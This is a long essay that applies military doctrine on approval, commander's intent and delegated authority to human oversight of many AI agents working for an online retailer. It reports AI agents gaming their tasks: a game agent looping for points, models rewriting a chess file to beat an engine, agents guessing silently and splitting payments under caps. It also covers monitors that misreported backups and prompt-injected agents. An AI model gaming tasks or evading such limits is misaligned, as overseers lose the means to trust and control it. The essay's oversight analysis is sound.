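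The Air Force's response shows how strict approval rules can prevent a system from acting in time. After the second shootdown, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. The people authorizing shots had a wider view of the sky, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask permission. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. He still thinks automatic mode is right against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people trying to authorize each shot.

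### When approval works

Approval can still work well for decisions that are rare, serious and easy to understand, and some engineers already use it that way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who usually runs three or four coding sessions at once without approving each step. But when an agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each review himself. Anthropic also advises users to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

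An overseer needs enough time to check each request properly. If the retailer's agents ask to change the structure of the live order database 12 times in a shift, the engineer can spend 10 minutes on each request and still have six hours for everything else. These requests also have to stand out. If a database change arrives between two $10 refunds, in the same kind of box with the same button, the engineer will probably approve it just as quickly.

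A request for approval must include information that could reveal a mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a clear display and a clear question, but no independent evidence that their target was an aircraft. A refund request should therefore show the bank's record of earlier payments next to the agent's summary. It should also make clear what approval will trigger, which the order to ready the launchers did not.

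The overseer must know the work well enough to recognize a bad request and be free to refuse it. That freedom disappears if waiting is dangerous, as it was for the Patriot crews, or if a manager complains whenever the agents stop. An employer can test both conditions by planting a few harmful requests among the real ones. Approval is worth keeping for a type of action if the overseer catches nearly all the planted requests.

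A new overseer who approves or vetoes every action for a few days also learns what the agents do, how they describe it and where they go wrong, and can use that knowledge later to write better limits. Hawley argues that crews have to learn from experience when they can trust a system and when it needs a closer look. It is best to start learning with one or two agents. With two of the retailer's agents, a newcomer would see about eight external actions an hour and have seven minutes for each.

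## Commander's intent: giving agents a purpose instead of steps

An overseer who approves every action has to make every decision, whereas armies delegate some decisions to subordinates. A commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve. Subordinates use this explanation, called the commander's intent, to decide what to do when the plan stops working. If the retailer's engineer could explain the purpose of the work to 50 agents in the same way, the agents might handle most of their 1,600 external actions as the engineer would have wanted.

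### What a statement of intent contains

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), which soldiers know as ADP 6-0, defines commander's intent as "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the desired end state. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, still treat it as current doctrine. Commanders can choose their own format, but a statement often has three parts:

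- The purpose explains why the operation matters to the larger force, and not just what the unit has to do.
- The key tasks are things the force as a whole must do to succeed, such as holding a piece of ground. They don't belong to any one unit, and the commander gives a reason for each.
- The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation is over. It can cover the commander's own troops, the enemy, the terrain and civilians.

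Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge while its brigade attacks a nearby town. The intent might read: "Keep enemy reinforcements out of the town until the brigade has taken it. Control the river crossings, because the reinforcements are on the far bank. At the end, the brigade holds the town and no enemy has crossed." The company arrives to find the bridge in ruins and enemy soldiers wading across a mile upstream. The order to seize the bridge is now useless, but a commander who knows its purpose will head upstream to stop the crossing.

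The Army wants the statement to be short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember, and says anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Commanders should write it themselves and, if possible, deliver it in person so subordinates can ask questions. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma, wrote the intention paragraph of his operation orders himself and left the rest to his staff.

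Commander's intent is one of seven principles of mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. The others are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Mission orders specify results, not methods, except where units have to coordinate closely. For example, landing troops by helicopter requires exact timing, while the ground attack that follows requires much less.

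Disciplined initiative means following the plan until it no longer fits the situation, then acting to achieve the commander's intent and reporting as soon as possible. The Army requires this of subordinates. When possible, subordinates report what they are about to do, then do it unless the commander objects. Risk acceptance means that commanders tolerate some honest mistakes in return.

### Where the idea came from

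Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, and the reformers who rebuilt it came to believe that officers on the spot often understood a battle better than headquarters did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that no plan was reliable beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to their subordinates. After wars with Denmark, Austria and France, the German army wrote this approach, *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", into its 1888 regulations. The U.S. Army had long used similar methods, but commander's intent first appeared in its main operations manual in 1982.

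Moltke also warned that a commander who constantly intervenes does other people's work and ends up with more tasks than he can carry out. An engineer with 1,600 approvals to get through is in much the same position.

One of the Army's examples is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943. About 3,400 American paratroopers were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the sea landings, but winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones. Small bands cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions were nearby, instead of spending hours trying to regroup. The most exaggerated German reports put the number of paratroopers at ten times the real figure.

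Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956 shows how this approach can go wrong. General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a destination, the Suez Canal, and 48 hours to get there, and told them not to ask for more men or vehicles. The commanders had so much independence that they failed to coordinate, and one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later regretted having so little control. A shared purpose doesn't determine who does which part of the work, and Carlini's 16 coding agents overwrote one another's fixes even though they all had the same goal.

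### A statement for the retailer's agents

The engineer at the online retailer could write an intent statement in under 100 words:

- Purpose: Each customer gets either the goods they paid for or their money back, and nobody else learns their personal details.
- Key tasks: Keep the live order database accurate, so that parcels reach the right people. Check refund claims against the bank's record, so that we never pay twice.
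- End state: When the shift ends, every unshipped order has a correct address. We have paid each valid claim once or listed it as waiting.
- Priority: A late payment is better than a wrong one.

The engineer adds a priority to the Army's three parts because the purpose gives agents a reason to pay quickly, while the second key task gives them a reason to hold back.

| Unforeseen case | Part that settles it | What the agent should do |
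|---|---|---|
| The payment software shows an error, but the money has already gone out | Key task on refunds | Look at the bank's record before trying again |
| A courier company collapses with parcels in its depot | Purpose | Arrange replacements or refunds instead of emailing tracking numbers |
| A clean-up job would delete old addresses, some of them for parcels that haven't shipped | End state | Keep those addresses |
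| A customer asks where a gift went, and the answer is another customer's address | Purpose | Confirm the delivery without giving the address |
| The bank's record is unavailable for an hour | Priority | List the claims as waiting |

The engineer who set limits in the afternoon and slept through the night wrote no rule against revealing an address. The purpose in the intent statement refers to personal details in general, so it covers that case even though its author never thought of gifts.

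The statement leaves other cases open. If a parcel arrives a day late and the customer wants the delivery fee back, an agent has to know whether the retailer counts that as a valid claim. An employee who had worked there for a year would know. If a storm delays 400 parcels, an agent could follow the stated purpose literally and refund all 400 customers, who would then receive their goods as well. The engineer would object strongly, even though the agent had followed the statement.

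### How often officers misread their commander

Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer, and David Woods, a human factors researcher, measured how well commanders communicated their intent in four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to prepare a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent a week preparing their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander.

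Each company commander then received two reports of a change on the battlefield. In one, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The statements of intent contained enough information to guide both decisions. The battalion commanders described what they expected each company commander to do, and afterwards judged whether the answers matched.

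Sixteen company commanders each received two reports and made a decision on each, for a total of 32 decisions. The battalion commanders accepted 17 (53 percent) as matching their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the right answer by coincidence. In three more, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander had described, but the battalion commander accepted it because the general line of thought seemed right. Without those six, the two agreed on 11 of 32 decisions, or 34 percent.

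Sixteen officers are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and a decision that doesn't match may still be a good one. The study also had no comparison group without a statement of intent, so we can't tell how much the statements helped. But the officers were professionals who had trained in the same army, had a week to study the order and had discussed their plans with the person who wrote it. An engineer who gives agents just a written paragraph shouldn't assume that they will do better.

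The company commanders who matched the intent tended to start by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognized that they had to coordinate with their neighbors before acting. Those who failed generally didn't mention the intent at all. Some wouldn't act without more information, and others stuck to their assigned task even though events nearby threatened the whole battalion's aim. In some cases, the two commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant. The retailer's term "valid claim" could cause the same kind of disagreement.

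The people who write the statements are partly at fault. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, collected 97 statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words and often didn't follow the Army's guidance on content and structure. One brigade commander at the National Training Center in California, who took pride in clear statements, wrote a long one that mostly told each unit how to fight. When a battalion commander asked what mattered most, the brigade commander gave the purpose more clearly in a few words than the written statement had: the battalion had to take care of one thing so that another unit could get through.

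Observers at other Army exercises found the same fault in smaller units. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* describes company commanders who put so much guidance in their intent statements that the intent became hard to tell from the plan. *Put the Commander back in Commander’s Intent*, an essay from the maritime security group CIMSEC, traces the problem to staff procedures that fill the statement with jargon.

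An agent can read 484 words as easily as 21, so the Army's concern about memory doesn't apply to it. But mixing method into the intent would still do harm. If the courier collapses and the statement includes "email each customer a tracking number", the agent can't tell whether that line is part of the goal or of the plan that just failed. The engineer should keep the two apart, for example by putting the usual steps in a separate file and stating that the purpose overrides them.

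### The backbrief

In a backbrief, a subordinate restates the order and explains how they plan to carry it out, so the commander can correct a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. Ulysses Grant and William Sherman did this by letter in the American Civil War. On April 4, 1864, Grant asked Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and to damage the Confederacy's resources as far inland as he could reach. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan.

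Sherman replied six days later. He repeated the two aims in his own words and promised not to let side issues distract him. He also said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. Grant could see from this that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted into the whole war.

Coding agents already do something similar when they propose a plan before starting work, and users often reject those plans. Backbriefs are good for catching a wrong goal, a missing step or a plan that needs something the subordinate doesn't have. The retailer's engineer might learn from one that an agent intends to check refund claims against the order database instead of the bank's record, even though the database doesn't record every payment.

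A backbrief is less useful when something unforeseen happens. The company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study had all briefed their plans back, yet most of their later decisions didn't properly match the intent. A backbrief tests whether subordinates understand the plan, but they need the intent when the plan has failed. A language model's restatement of an order is also weak evidence that it understands the order, because language models can easily produce fluent paraphrases.

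One remedy for human units is to rehearse surprises. The battalion's second-in-command writes three to five reports in which the mission has become impossible or unexpectedly easy. The commander records a video explaining what each subordinate should do, and the subordinates record what they would do. They then watch the recordings together to find out why their answers differ, for example because they define a term differently or because someone trusts the written order too much.

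This exercise takes up a lot of officers' time, but an engineer can run it on agents in an afternoon. The engineer writes 20 awkward cases and the answer they want for each, gives the cases to a copy of the agent in a test environment, and compares its answers with their own. At three minutes per case, the comparison takes an hour. The engineer should write their answers before running the agent and compare strictly, since battalion commanders who had stated their answers beforehand still accepted three different decisions.

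Twenty matches out of 20 would be encouraging but not proof. An agent that misreads 14 percent of such cases would still get all 20 right about one time in 20. The result also applies only to the kinds of cases the engineer thought of, and to the agent as it was that day. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing and evaluation practices, identified eight assumptions that established methods make, and found that agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent that keeps a memory is not the same system a week later, even if nobody has changed it. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, such as how an agent behaves within a tightly bounded mission. The engineer therefore needs to repeat the exercise whenever the agent gets a new model or tool, or has accumulated a few weeks of notes.

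### Does intent work without shared years?

The attraction of intent for someone with many agents is that one statement serves all of them. If the engineer spends two hours writing and testing it, that comes to 2.4 minutes per agent for 50 agents and about 7 seconds per agent for 1,000. But the Army's doctrine makes intent depend on things that a paragraph can't supply, which suggests an argument against using it for agents:

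1. Intent can guide subordinates only if they are competent, share the commander's understanding of the situation, and have a relationship of mutual trust with the commander.
2. Subordinates acquire these through years of training and service with other people.
3. An AI agent has had no such years.

Conclusion: intent cannot guide AI agents.

The third premise is true, but the second is doubtful even for soldiers. The U.S. Army says there are few shortcuts to trust, but it also expects hastily assembled units to work together by relying on a common doctrine and professional language. In Shattuck and Woods's study, the company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the data gave no sign that those with longer service matched the intent better. However, the study had so few officers that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. An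 agent still needs the competence, understanding and trust, but it might get them some other way, so each has to be considered separately.

Competence is the easiest to supply, because training gives a model more knowledge of software, accounting and consumer law than most employees of an online shop have. But mission command also requires noticing when the plan no longer fits, a skill that several officers in the study lacked. An agent that is excellent at issuing refunds can still fail to notice that this morning's refunds all have the same odd cause. The rehearsed surprises test that skill directly, unlike ordinary tests of whether the agent completes its tasks.

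Shared understanding includes both general and local knowledge. A model has learned general knowledge from a vast amount of human writing, such as what a refund is, why people dislike strangers knowing their address, and what an apology should sound like. In that respect it resembles an officer who attended the same schools as the commander. Its training doesn't include local facts, for example that the retailer promised its largest customer special treatment last week, or that "urgent" in this company's database means nothing because everybody ticks the box. Soldiers pick up such facts over meals and on exercises, but the engineer has to write them down for the model and keep them up to date because, as the Army warns its commanders, shared understanding is perishable.

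A commander has to trust subordinates to use their freedom well. An overseer of AI agents can base that trust on test results and records of past work, as long as the records don't come only from the agents. Subordinates also have to trust the commander to stand by them if an honest decision goes wrong, or they'll be afraid to decide anything. An agent has no career to protect, so it may not need that assurance.

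But fear of blame also makes people careful. Officers deciding whether to stretch an order know they will have to explain it afterwards to people whose respect matters. An agent has no comparable restraint except what it gained in training. Soldiers also observe unwritten limits, because they have learned the law of war and grown up with ordinary decency. A commander who orders them to keep reinforcements out of a town doesn't need to tell them not to poison the river. An agent's training supplies many such limits, but an overseer can't tell from a paragraph of intent which ones the agent lacks.

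The overseer also has to show restraint. Matei and Reed write that in mission command, detailed reports ideally go up and short, purposeful guidance comes down. They warn that when AI lets senior commanders see everything on the battlefield, commanders will be tempted to closely supervise every tactical decision. The retailer's engineer can open any agent's record at any moment and faces the same temptation. If the engineer spends two hours correcting one agent's wording, nobody looks at the other 49 during that time.

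The conclusion doesn't follow, but the argument does show what the overseer has to make up for. The most serious gap, which has no counterpart among soldiers, is that agents copied from one model and given the same statement will tend to misread it in the same way. The company commanders who missed their superior's intent went wrong in different ways. Suppose each of 50 agents has a 10 percent chance of misreading the statement in some new situation. If they err independently, about five go wrong, and the engineer may notice that they disagree with the other 45. If they all read it alike, there's a 90 percent chance that none goes wrong and a 10 percent chance that all 50 do, with no disagreement to notice. The average is five in both cases. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because a model's output varies from run to run. Passing the statement down through lead agents adds more chances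 for it to change.

### Following the letter, and failing to ask

A subordinate can defeat the purpose of an instruction while obeying its words. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could hit the same targets over and over, and it circled there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average.

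That program learned from a score and couldn't read instructions. Language models can, but they may still take an instruction further than the writer meant. In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to win against a powerful chess engine. Some models, including DeepSeek's R1, often tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine, for example by rewriting the file that stored the pieces' positions. Those models are old by now, and it's reasonable to object that the instruction never mentioned fair play, but most instructions that busy people write also leave such limits unstated.

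If the researchers had added that they wanted to learn how well the model plays chess, cheating would plainly have defeated the purpose. Stating a purpose therefore helps against an agent that takes a task too literally, but it helps much less when the agent treats the end state itself as the target. For example, an agent can make "We have paid each valid claim once or listed it as waiting" true by listing all the claims as waiting, or by marking the difficult ones as invalid. Mission command deliberately leaves the means open, so an overseer who uses it for agents must separately specify which means are off limits.

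When instructions are unclear, the simplest solution is for the agent to ask. In 2025, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied this by giving coding agents descriptions of software problems with important details missing. The agents solved considerably more of the problems when they questioned a simulated user, but they tended not to ask unless the researchers encouraged them to. Most also had trouble telling an incomplete description from a complete one. This second failure is more worrying for an overseer, because an agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed, and it won't mention in its finished work that it guessed.

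Copying the Army's advice for doubtful cases would be risky. A soldier who is unsure whether to contact the commander or seize an opportunity should act, provided that the action is within the intent. A 1941 field manual warned that inaction would bring more severe censure than an error of judgment. This makes sense in battle, where the enemy can exploit a delay. But a customer who waits until tomorrow for a refund loses very little, while an agent that deletes the wrong addresses may leave the retailer unable to deliver. Telling agents to "show initiative within my intent" would give them a preference for action that suits war much better than a shop, whereas the engineer's "a late payment is better than a wrong one" would lead them to wait when unsure.

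### Ordering drones about in plain English

The U.S. military is now trying to give machines orders the way commanders give them to people. On January 13, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley, announced a contest for an "orchestrator", software that turns a person's spoken or written orders into instructions for a mixed group of drones (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The contest offers up to $100 million in awards, and companies had until January 25 to apply. It consists of "sprints" of increasing difficulty. Any company that fails one is eliminated, and those that perform well can move straight to further contracts.

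According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), American commanders need swarms because they can't spare the troops to operate drones one at a time, as Ukrainian units do. In one earlier U.S. Navy trial, about a dozen boats performed very simple maneuvers, and another trial used choreographed movements. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI are among the challenge's entrants.

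Lieutenant General Frank Donovan directs the Pentagon group that runs the contest with the Defense Innovation Unit and the Navy. He wants people to command drones through "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of menus, which is close to stating intent. The sample orders in the guidance for companies are much more basic. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes two of them. One is to place craft 1 to 5 "in echelon left", a slanting formation, and the other is to hold position and save battery power until further orders, unless a threat crosses a certain line.

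Neither order contains a purpose. The first prescribes a method, and the second adds an exception the commander has foreseen. If a threat stops just short of the line and starts firing, software that has only the order to follow will keep saving its battery. Solving the hard problem of understanding speech over the noise of battle would save an operator a lot of time, but an order in plain English can be just as rigid as one chosen from a menu.

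The guidance also requires the software to plan for several kinds of drones at once, adapt the plan to new information without stopping to ask, and keep working when jamming or terrain cuts the link to the operator. Breaking Defense quotes a further requirement that the display accurately show which drones are in contact and what they are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who orders a halt and doesn't know that half the drones never received it is worse off than one who knows the link is down. It would make sense for the retailer's dashboard, too, to show which agents are still working from this morning's version of the intent.

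A related Pentagon experiment on January 8 was much simpler. A leader drone guided three others, which struck three simulated tanks within seconds of one another. One person had chosen the targets in advance and left only the method of attack to the software.

The contest was supposed to take about six months. In November, ten months after the launch, the department announced progress but no winners or test scores. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department will publish the results when the challenge is complete. Until then, people outside the program don't know how reliably any of the entries can carry out an order after the situation has changed. Shattuck and Woods's method would be a good way to test this. Evaluators would give the software an order, cut the link, change the situation, and compare what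 the drones do with what the commander had written down beforehand.

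## Delegated authority: setting what agents may do without asking

A statement of intent leaves agents free to choose their methods, but some methods are too dangerous for agents to choose on their own. Armies therefore combine intent with limits. A subordinate may act within the limits without asking, but needs permission to go beyond them. The right to decide certain matters alone is called delegated authority, and the superior who grants it remains responsible for how subordinates use it.

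### How armed forces set limits

Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. At a checkpoint, for example, they might require a soldier to signal and then fire a warning shot before shooting at a car that doesn't stop. Senior commanders, advised by lawyers, issue the rules, so one decision at headquarters governs thousands of soldiers. The rules usually preserve the right to self-defense.

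Air-defense commanders also need limits that they can change within minutes. *JP 3-01*, the U.S. military's doctrine on air and missile threats, defines three weapons control statuses:

- Under "weapons free", a unit may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly.
- Under "weapons tight", the normal status, a unit may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defense or when a higher authority orders it to.

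Under free, the unit may shoot down an aircraft that nobody can identify, while under tight it must let the aircraft pass. A commander chooses between them by asking whether it would be worse to shoot down an aircraft that isn't hostile or to let a hostile one through.

The same settings would work for refunds. An agent set to "free" pays a refund unless the bank's record shows an earlier payment. An agent set to "tight" pays only after the record confirms there was none, and an agent set to "hold" pays only when the engineer orders it to. If the bank's record is unavailable for an hour, agents set to "free" keep paying while agents set to "tight" wait.

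A commander can set different statuses for different weapons, areas and times. For example, a zone around a government building can be weapons free while the surrounding area stays weapons tight. Ballistic missiles leave little time to decide, so the doctrine puts the authority to engage them at the lowest practical level. For other threats, a control center should keep that authority as long as it can manage the battle. A commander who delegates it must specify the conditions and limits. U.S. Air Force doctrine bases these on the level of threat and the complexity of the fighting.

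Regional air-defense commanders may raise the warning level in their own area, but may not lower it below the level set for the whole force. An overseer could give a lead agent the same one-way power. The lead agent could cut another agent's refund limit when something looks odd, but not raise it.

Armies also use geographic boundaries. A ground unit can generally move and fire inside its own area, but has to coordinate before it fires into a neighbor's. Units therefore need to ask much less often, but problems tend to occur at the boundaries. *JP 3-01* calls the boundaries between sectors and units "areas of risk" and says units should rehearse their coordination there as well as plan it. Similarly, if one group of agents handles refunds and another handles replacements, a customer whose parcel is lost may well receive both.

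All of these limits depend on identifying the situation correctly. Even weapons hold would not necessarily have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew thought a missile was coming straight at them. Similarly, a rule against duplicate refunds fails if the agent can't recognize a duplicate.

### Command by negation

Warships may face aircraft, submarines and other ships at once, too many threats for one officer to handle. In the late 1970s, Captain Stuart Landersman of the U.S. Navy devised a way to divide the work, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986). The senior commander puts one officer in charge of air defense, another in charge of hunting submarines, and so on.

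Under *JP 3-32*, the U.S. joint doctrine for maritime operations, each officer with delegated authority takes whatever action is required without delay and keeps the commander informed. The commander intervenes only to stop or change an action. The Navy calls this command by negation, and NATO calls it command by veto.

A veto over single actions, such as a 30-second window to stop a drone from firing, requires someone to look at every action. Under command by negation, the commander instead delegates a whole function, after the force has planned its responses to the expected threats, and then follows events through reports. The subordinate can act without announcing each action and waiting. The commander keeps close control of some matters, including the projection of power. Subordinates called "coordinators", who manage resources such as helicopters, have less freedom than others. They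 carry out tasks but may not act on their own initiative.

The retailer's engineer could put a group of agents in charge of refunds and read a running summary of their work. If the summary shows that they are refunding every parcel delayed by a storm, the engineer can stop hundreds of payments with one order. But the engineer can't recall refunds already sent, and can object only to what the summary shows. Command by negation therefore suits functions in which the first few mistakes are tolerable.

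### Authority can be delegated, responsibility cannot

Armed forces hold that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. If a ship runs aground while the captain is asleep and a junior officer is in charge of the bridge, the navy will usually hold both accountable. Otherwise a captain could escape blame for any risky decision by letting someone else make it.

The principle gives a superior a reason to delegate carefully. The captain decides who is fit to take the bridge, what that person may do alone, and when that person must wake the captain. An overseer of AI agents makes equivalent decisions about which actions the agents may take and whose permission they need.

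### Sorting the agents' actions

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., February 2026) recommends stricter controls when a task has serious consequences or its effects are hard to undo. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, can't be undone. How often an action occurs also matters, because the engineer has time to approve only fairly rare ones.

Suppose the engineer sorts the 1,600 external actions of a typical shift as follows:

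| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Harm from one mistake | Times per shift | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard email to a customer about their own order | No | Slight confusion | 700 | Free |
| Refund of up to $200, after checking the bank's record | Sometimes | Up to $200 | 600 | Free |
| Address correction that the customer asked for | Yes, until the parcel ships | One lost parcel | 250 | Free |
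| Refund of more than $200 | Sometimes | Possibly thousands of dollars | 38 | Needs approval |
| Change to the structure of the live order database | Slowly, from a backup | Hours without orders | 12 | Needs approval |
| Deletion of live order records or backups | No | Possibly the whole business | 0 | Forbidden |

The rule for each action depends on more than one column. For example, an email can't be unsent, but a clumsy one does so little harm that the agents can send it without asking.

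The engineer now has 50 requests to approve. At two minutes for each large refund and ten for each database change, reviewing them takes 3 hours and 16 minutes, so the engineer can check each one properly and still do other work. The agents will still make mistakes in the actions they take without asking, but a duplicate refund can't cost more than $200.

Actions that are frequent, harmful and irreversible are hard to set rules for, because letting agents take them freely is dangerous and requiring approval for each one would cause approval fatigue. The best solution is often to change the action so that it can be undone for a while. For example, if agents have to remove hundreds of old addresses every shift, the software can hide each address for 30 days before erasing it, which gives the engineer a month to discover that it was still needed for a parcel. Holding outgoing emails for ten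 minutes would help in the same way, but would slow replies.

### From rules to permissions

Enforcing these rules in software is much safer than only writing them into the agents' instructions, because models sometimes misread or ignore instructions. The payment software can reject any refund above $200 that the engineer hasn't approved, whatever the agent has concluded. Similarly, if the agents' login doesn't have permission to delete records, they can't delete one even if they find a good reason to.

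Tomašev and colleagues design a more elaborate system of this kind. They have in mind markets where agents from different companies bid for one another's work, but most of their rules on permissions would suit a single company:

1. Before handing over a task, the delegator makes sure that it can verify the result. If it can't, it divides the task into smaller pieces until it can verify each one.
2. An agent's record determines how much authority it gets. An agent without a good record faces caps on the value of its transactions and compulsory oversight, while one with a strong record works with little intervention.
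3. Routine, reversible tasks come with standing permissions. For high-stakes tasks, the agent gets access only for as long as the task lasts, and a human may have to approve it first.
4. An agent that passes on part of its work passes on only the permissions that this part needs.
5. If an agent's record suddenly worsens, or software detects suspicious behavior, the system cancels its permissions and those of every agent further down the chain.

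Suppose a lead agent with access to orders, payments and addresses asks another agent whether the bank has refunded one customer. Under the fourth rule, the second agent can read that customer's payments and nothing else. If a malicious email tricks it into trying to send money or collect addresses, the attempt fails.

In a long chain of agents, the person at the top can't inspect what happens five steps down. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for what follows or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. The first option makes sense only if a company or an insurer stands behind the agent, since software can't pay damages.

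The paper proposes a design but reports no trial of it. Its second rule looks the weakest because, as Tomašev and colleagues admit, an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A good record earned by one version of a model also shows little about the version that replaces it. The rules on narrow and temporary permissions don't depend on an agent's reputation, so an overseer can adopt them now.

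### An operator who kept the final decisions

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a person who delegated a great deal but kept a few decisions for herself. She ran a software platform that a healthcare practice used for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. She had no formal training in software engineering, so she could not have built the platform alone or checked its code line by line. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

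The operator described a feature and approved or revised the agent's plan for it. A coding agent wrote the code, which had to pass the project's tests. A second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the change. The operator then tried the change in a private test copy of the platform, and it reached the live platform only if she approved it. The system's design and file permissions prevented the coding agents from ever accessing live data.

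The operator also controlled the agents' rulebook. Agents reread it at the start of every session and could propose new lessons for it, but she decided which ones to keep. Keeping that decision for herself was sensible, since one bad lesson could have spoiled every later session. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she exercised control mainly where an agent's output would last or take effect.

This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as it should, but less well for things she couldn't. Several monitors reported on steps in the backup process without confirming that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure. In the most serious incident, a monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. If the monitor had been allowed only to report the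 problem, its mistake would have caused a false alarm instead. An overseer should therefore sort monitors' actions as carefully as those of the agents they watch.

The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed, so she had failures recreated on purpose to see whether the tests caught them. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside lists of security concerns and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. They caution that this doesn't establish that the platform was secure. They studied only one operator, who had helped create the process and might have seen it too favorably, and they had no second project for comparison. The case shows that a person can keep a real say over software she can't read, but it doesn't show that the software had fewer faults as a result.

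### Why limits scale

A limit takes the same effort to write for 50 agents as for 1,000. The payment software applies the $200 cap to every refund, at any hour, without the engineer's attention. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an investor setting in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades may happen while the investor sleeps, but it is fair to call them the investor's own. The paper adds that the law has long allowed control over large workforces through delegated authority of defined scope.

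As the number of agents grows, one person can't keep up with even the remaining approvals. With 1,000 agents doing the same mix of work, the retailer's engineer would receive 1,000 requests a shift instead of 50, and checking them properly would take 65 hours. The engineer therefore has to move more kinds of action out of the approval class, either by making them safe enough to allow without asking or by forbidding them.

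Limits also can't cover what their author never thought of. Blycha and colleagues concede this, though they want companies to turn legal limits into software that checks each act before it happens. They discuss an agent that runs an online business profitably by dubious means. Neither a cap on each deal's value nor a list of approved customers would stop a pricing trick that misleads those customers. The researchers propose that a second AI system compare such acts with a standard written in ordinary language and pass doubtful ones to a person. They have not yet measured how much harm their layered safeguards would prevent.

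### When permitted actions add up

A limit on each action does not limit the total. If all 1,600 external actions in a shift were $200 refunds, the retailer would pay out $320,000 without any agent breaking the rule. An agent could also split a $500 claim into three payments, perhaps only because the software had rejected the full amount.

The engineer therefore needs a budget as well as a cap. Suppose the 600 ordinary refunds average $25 each, which totals $15,000 a shift. A ceiling of $20,000 for the whole group leaves some room for a busy day and cuts the worst possible loss by about 94 percent. A separate limit per order would catch the claim split into three parts.

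A spending ceiling has to apply to the whole group of agents. If 50 agents each have a budget of $400, they can spend $20,000 in total, but that total doubles if a lead agent starts 50 more with the same budget. Blycha and colleagues therefore want one instrument to set both the combined ceilings for a group of agents and the number of further agents each may create.

The software must also track the budget correctly when many agents act at once. Suppose $200 remains and 50 agents check the budget in the same second. Each finds enough for a $200 refund, and together they pay out $10,000. To prevent this, the payment software must deduct each refund from the budget before it processes the next request.

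A budget limits how much agents can lose by mistake, but it also stops their work when they reach it. If the agents wrongly decide to refund 400 storm-delayed parcels at $60 each, the budget stops them before they spend the full $24,000, but only after most of it has gone. If the claims are valid, some customers have to wait until the engineer raises the budget.

Money is the easiest thing to add up, but other totals need limits too. An agent that may open any one customer's record can copy the whole customer list by opening records one after another, unless the number it may open is limited. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious person can split an illegal job into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a different agent. A budget won't reliably catch this, because nobody knows in advance which quantity to count.

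### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An agent's permissions can also be much wider than its task requires. PocketOS, a small company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms, lost its live database this way on April 24, 2026. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, based on a public post by the founder, Jeremy Crane, and an interview with him.

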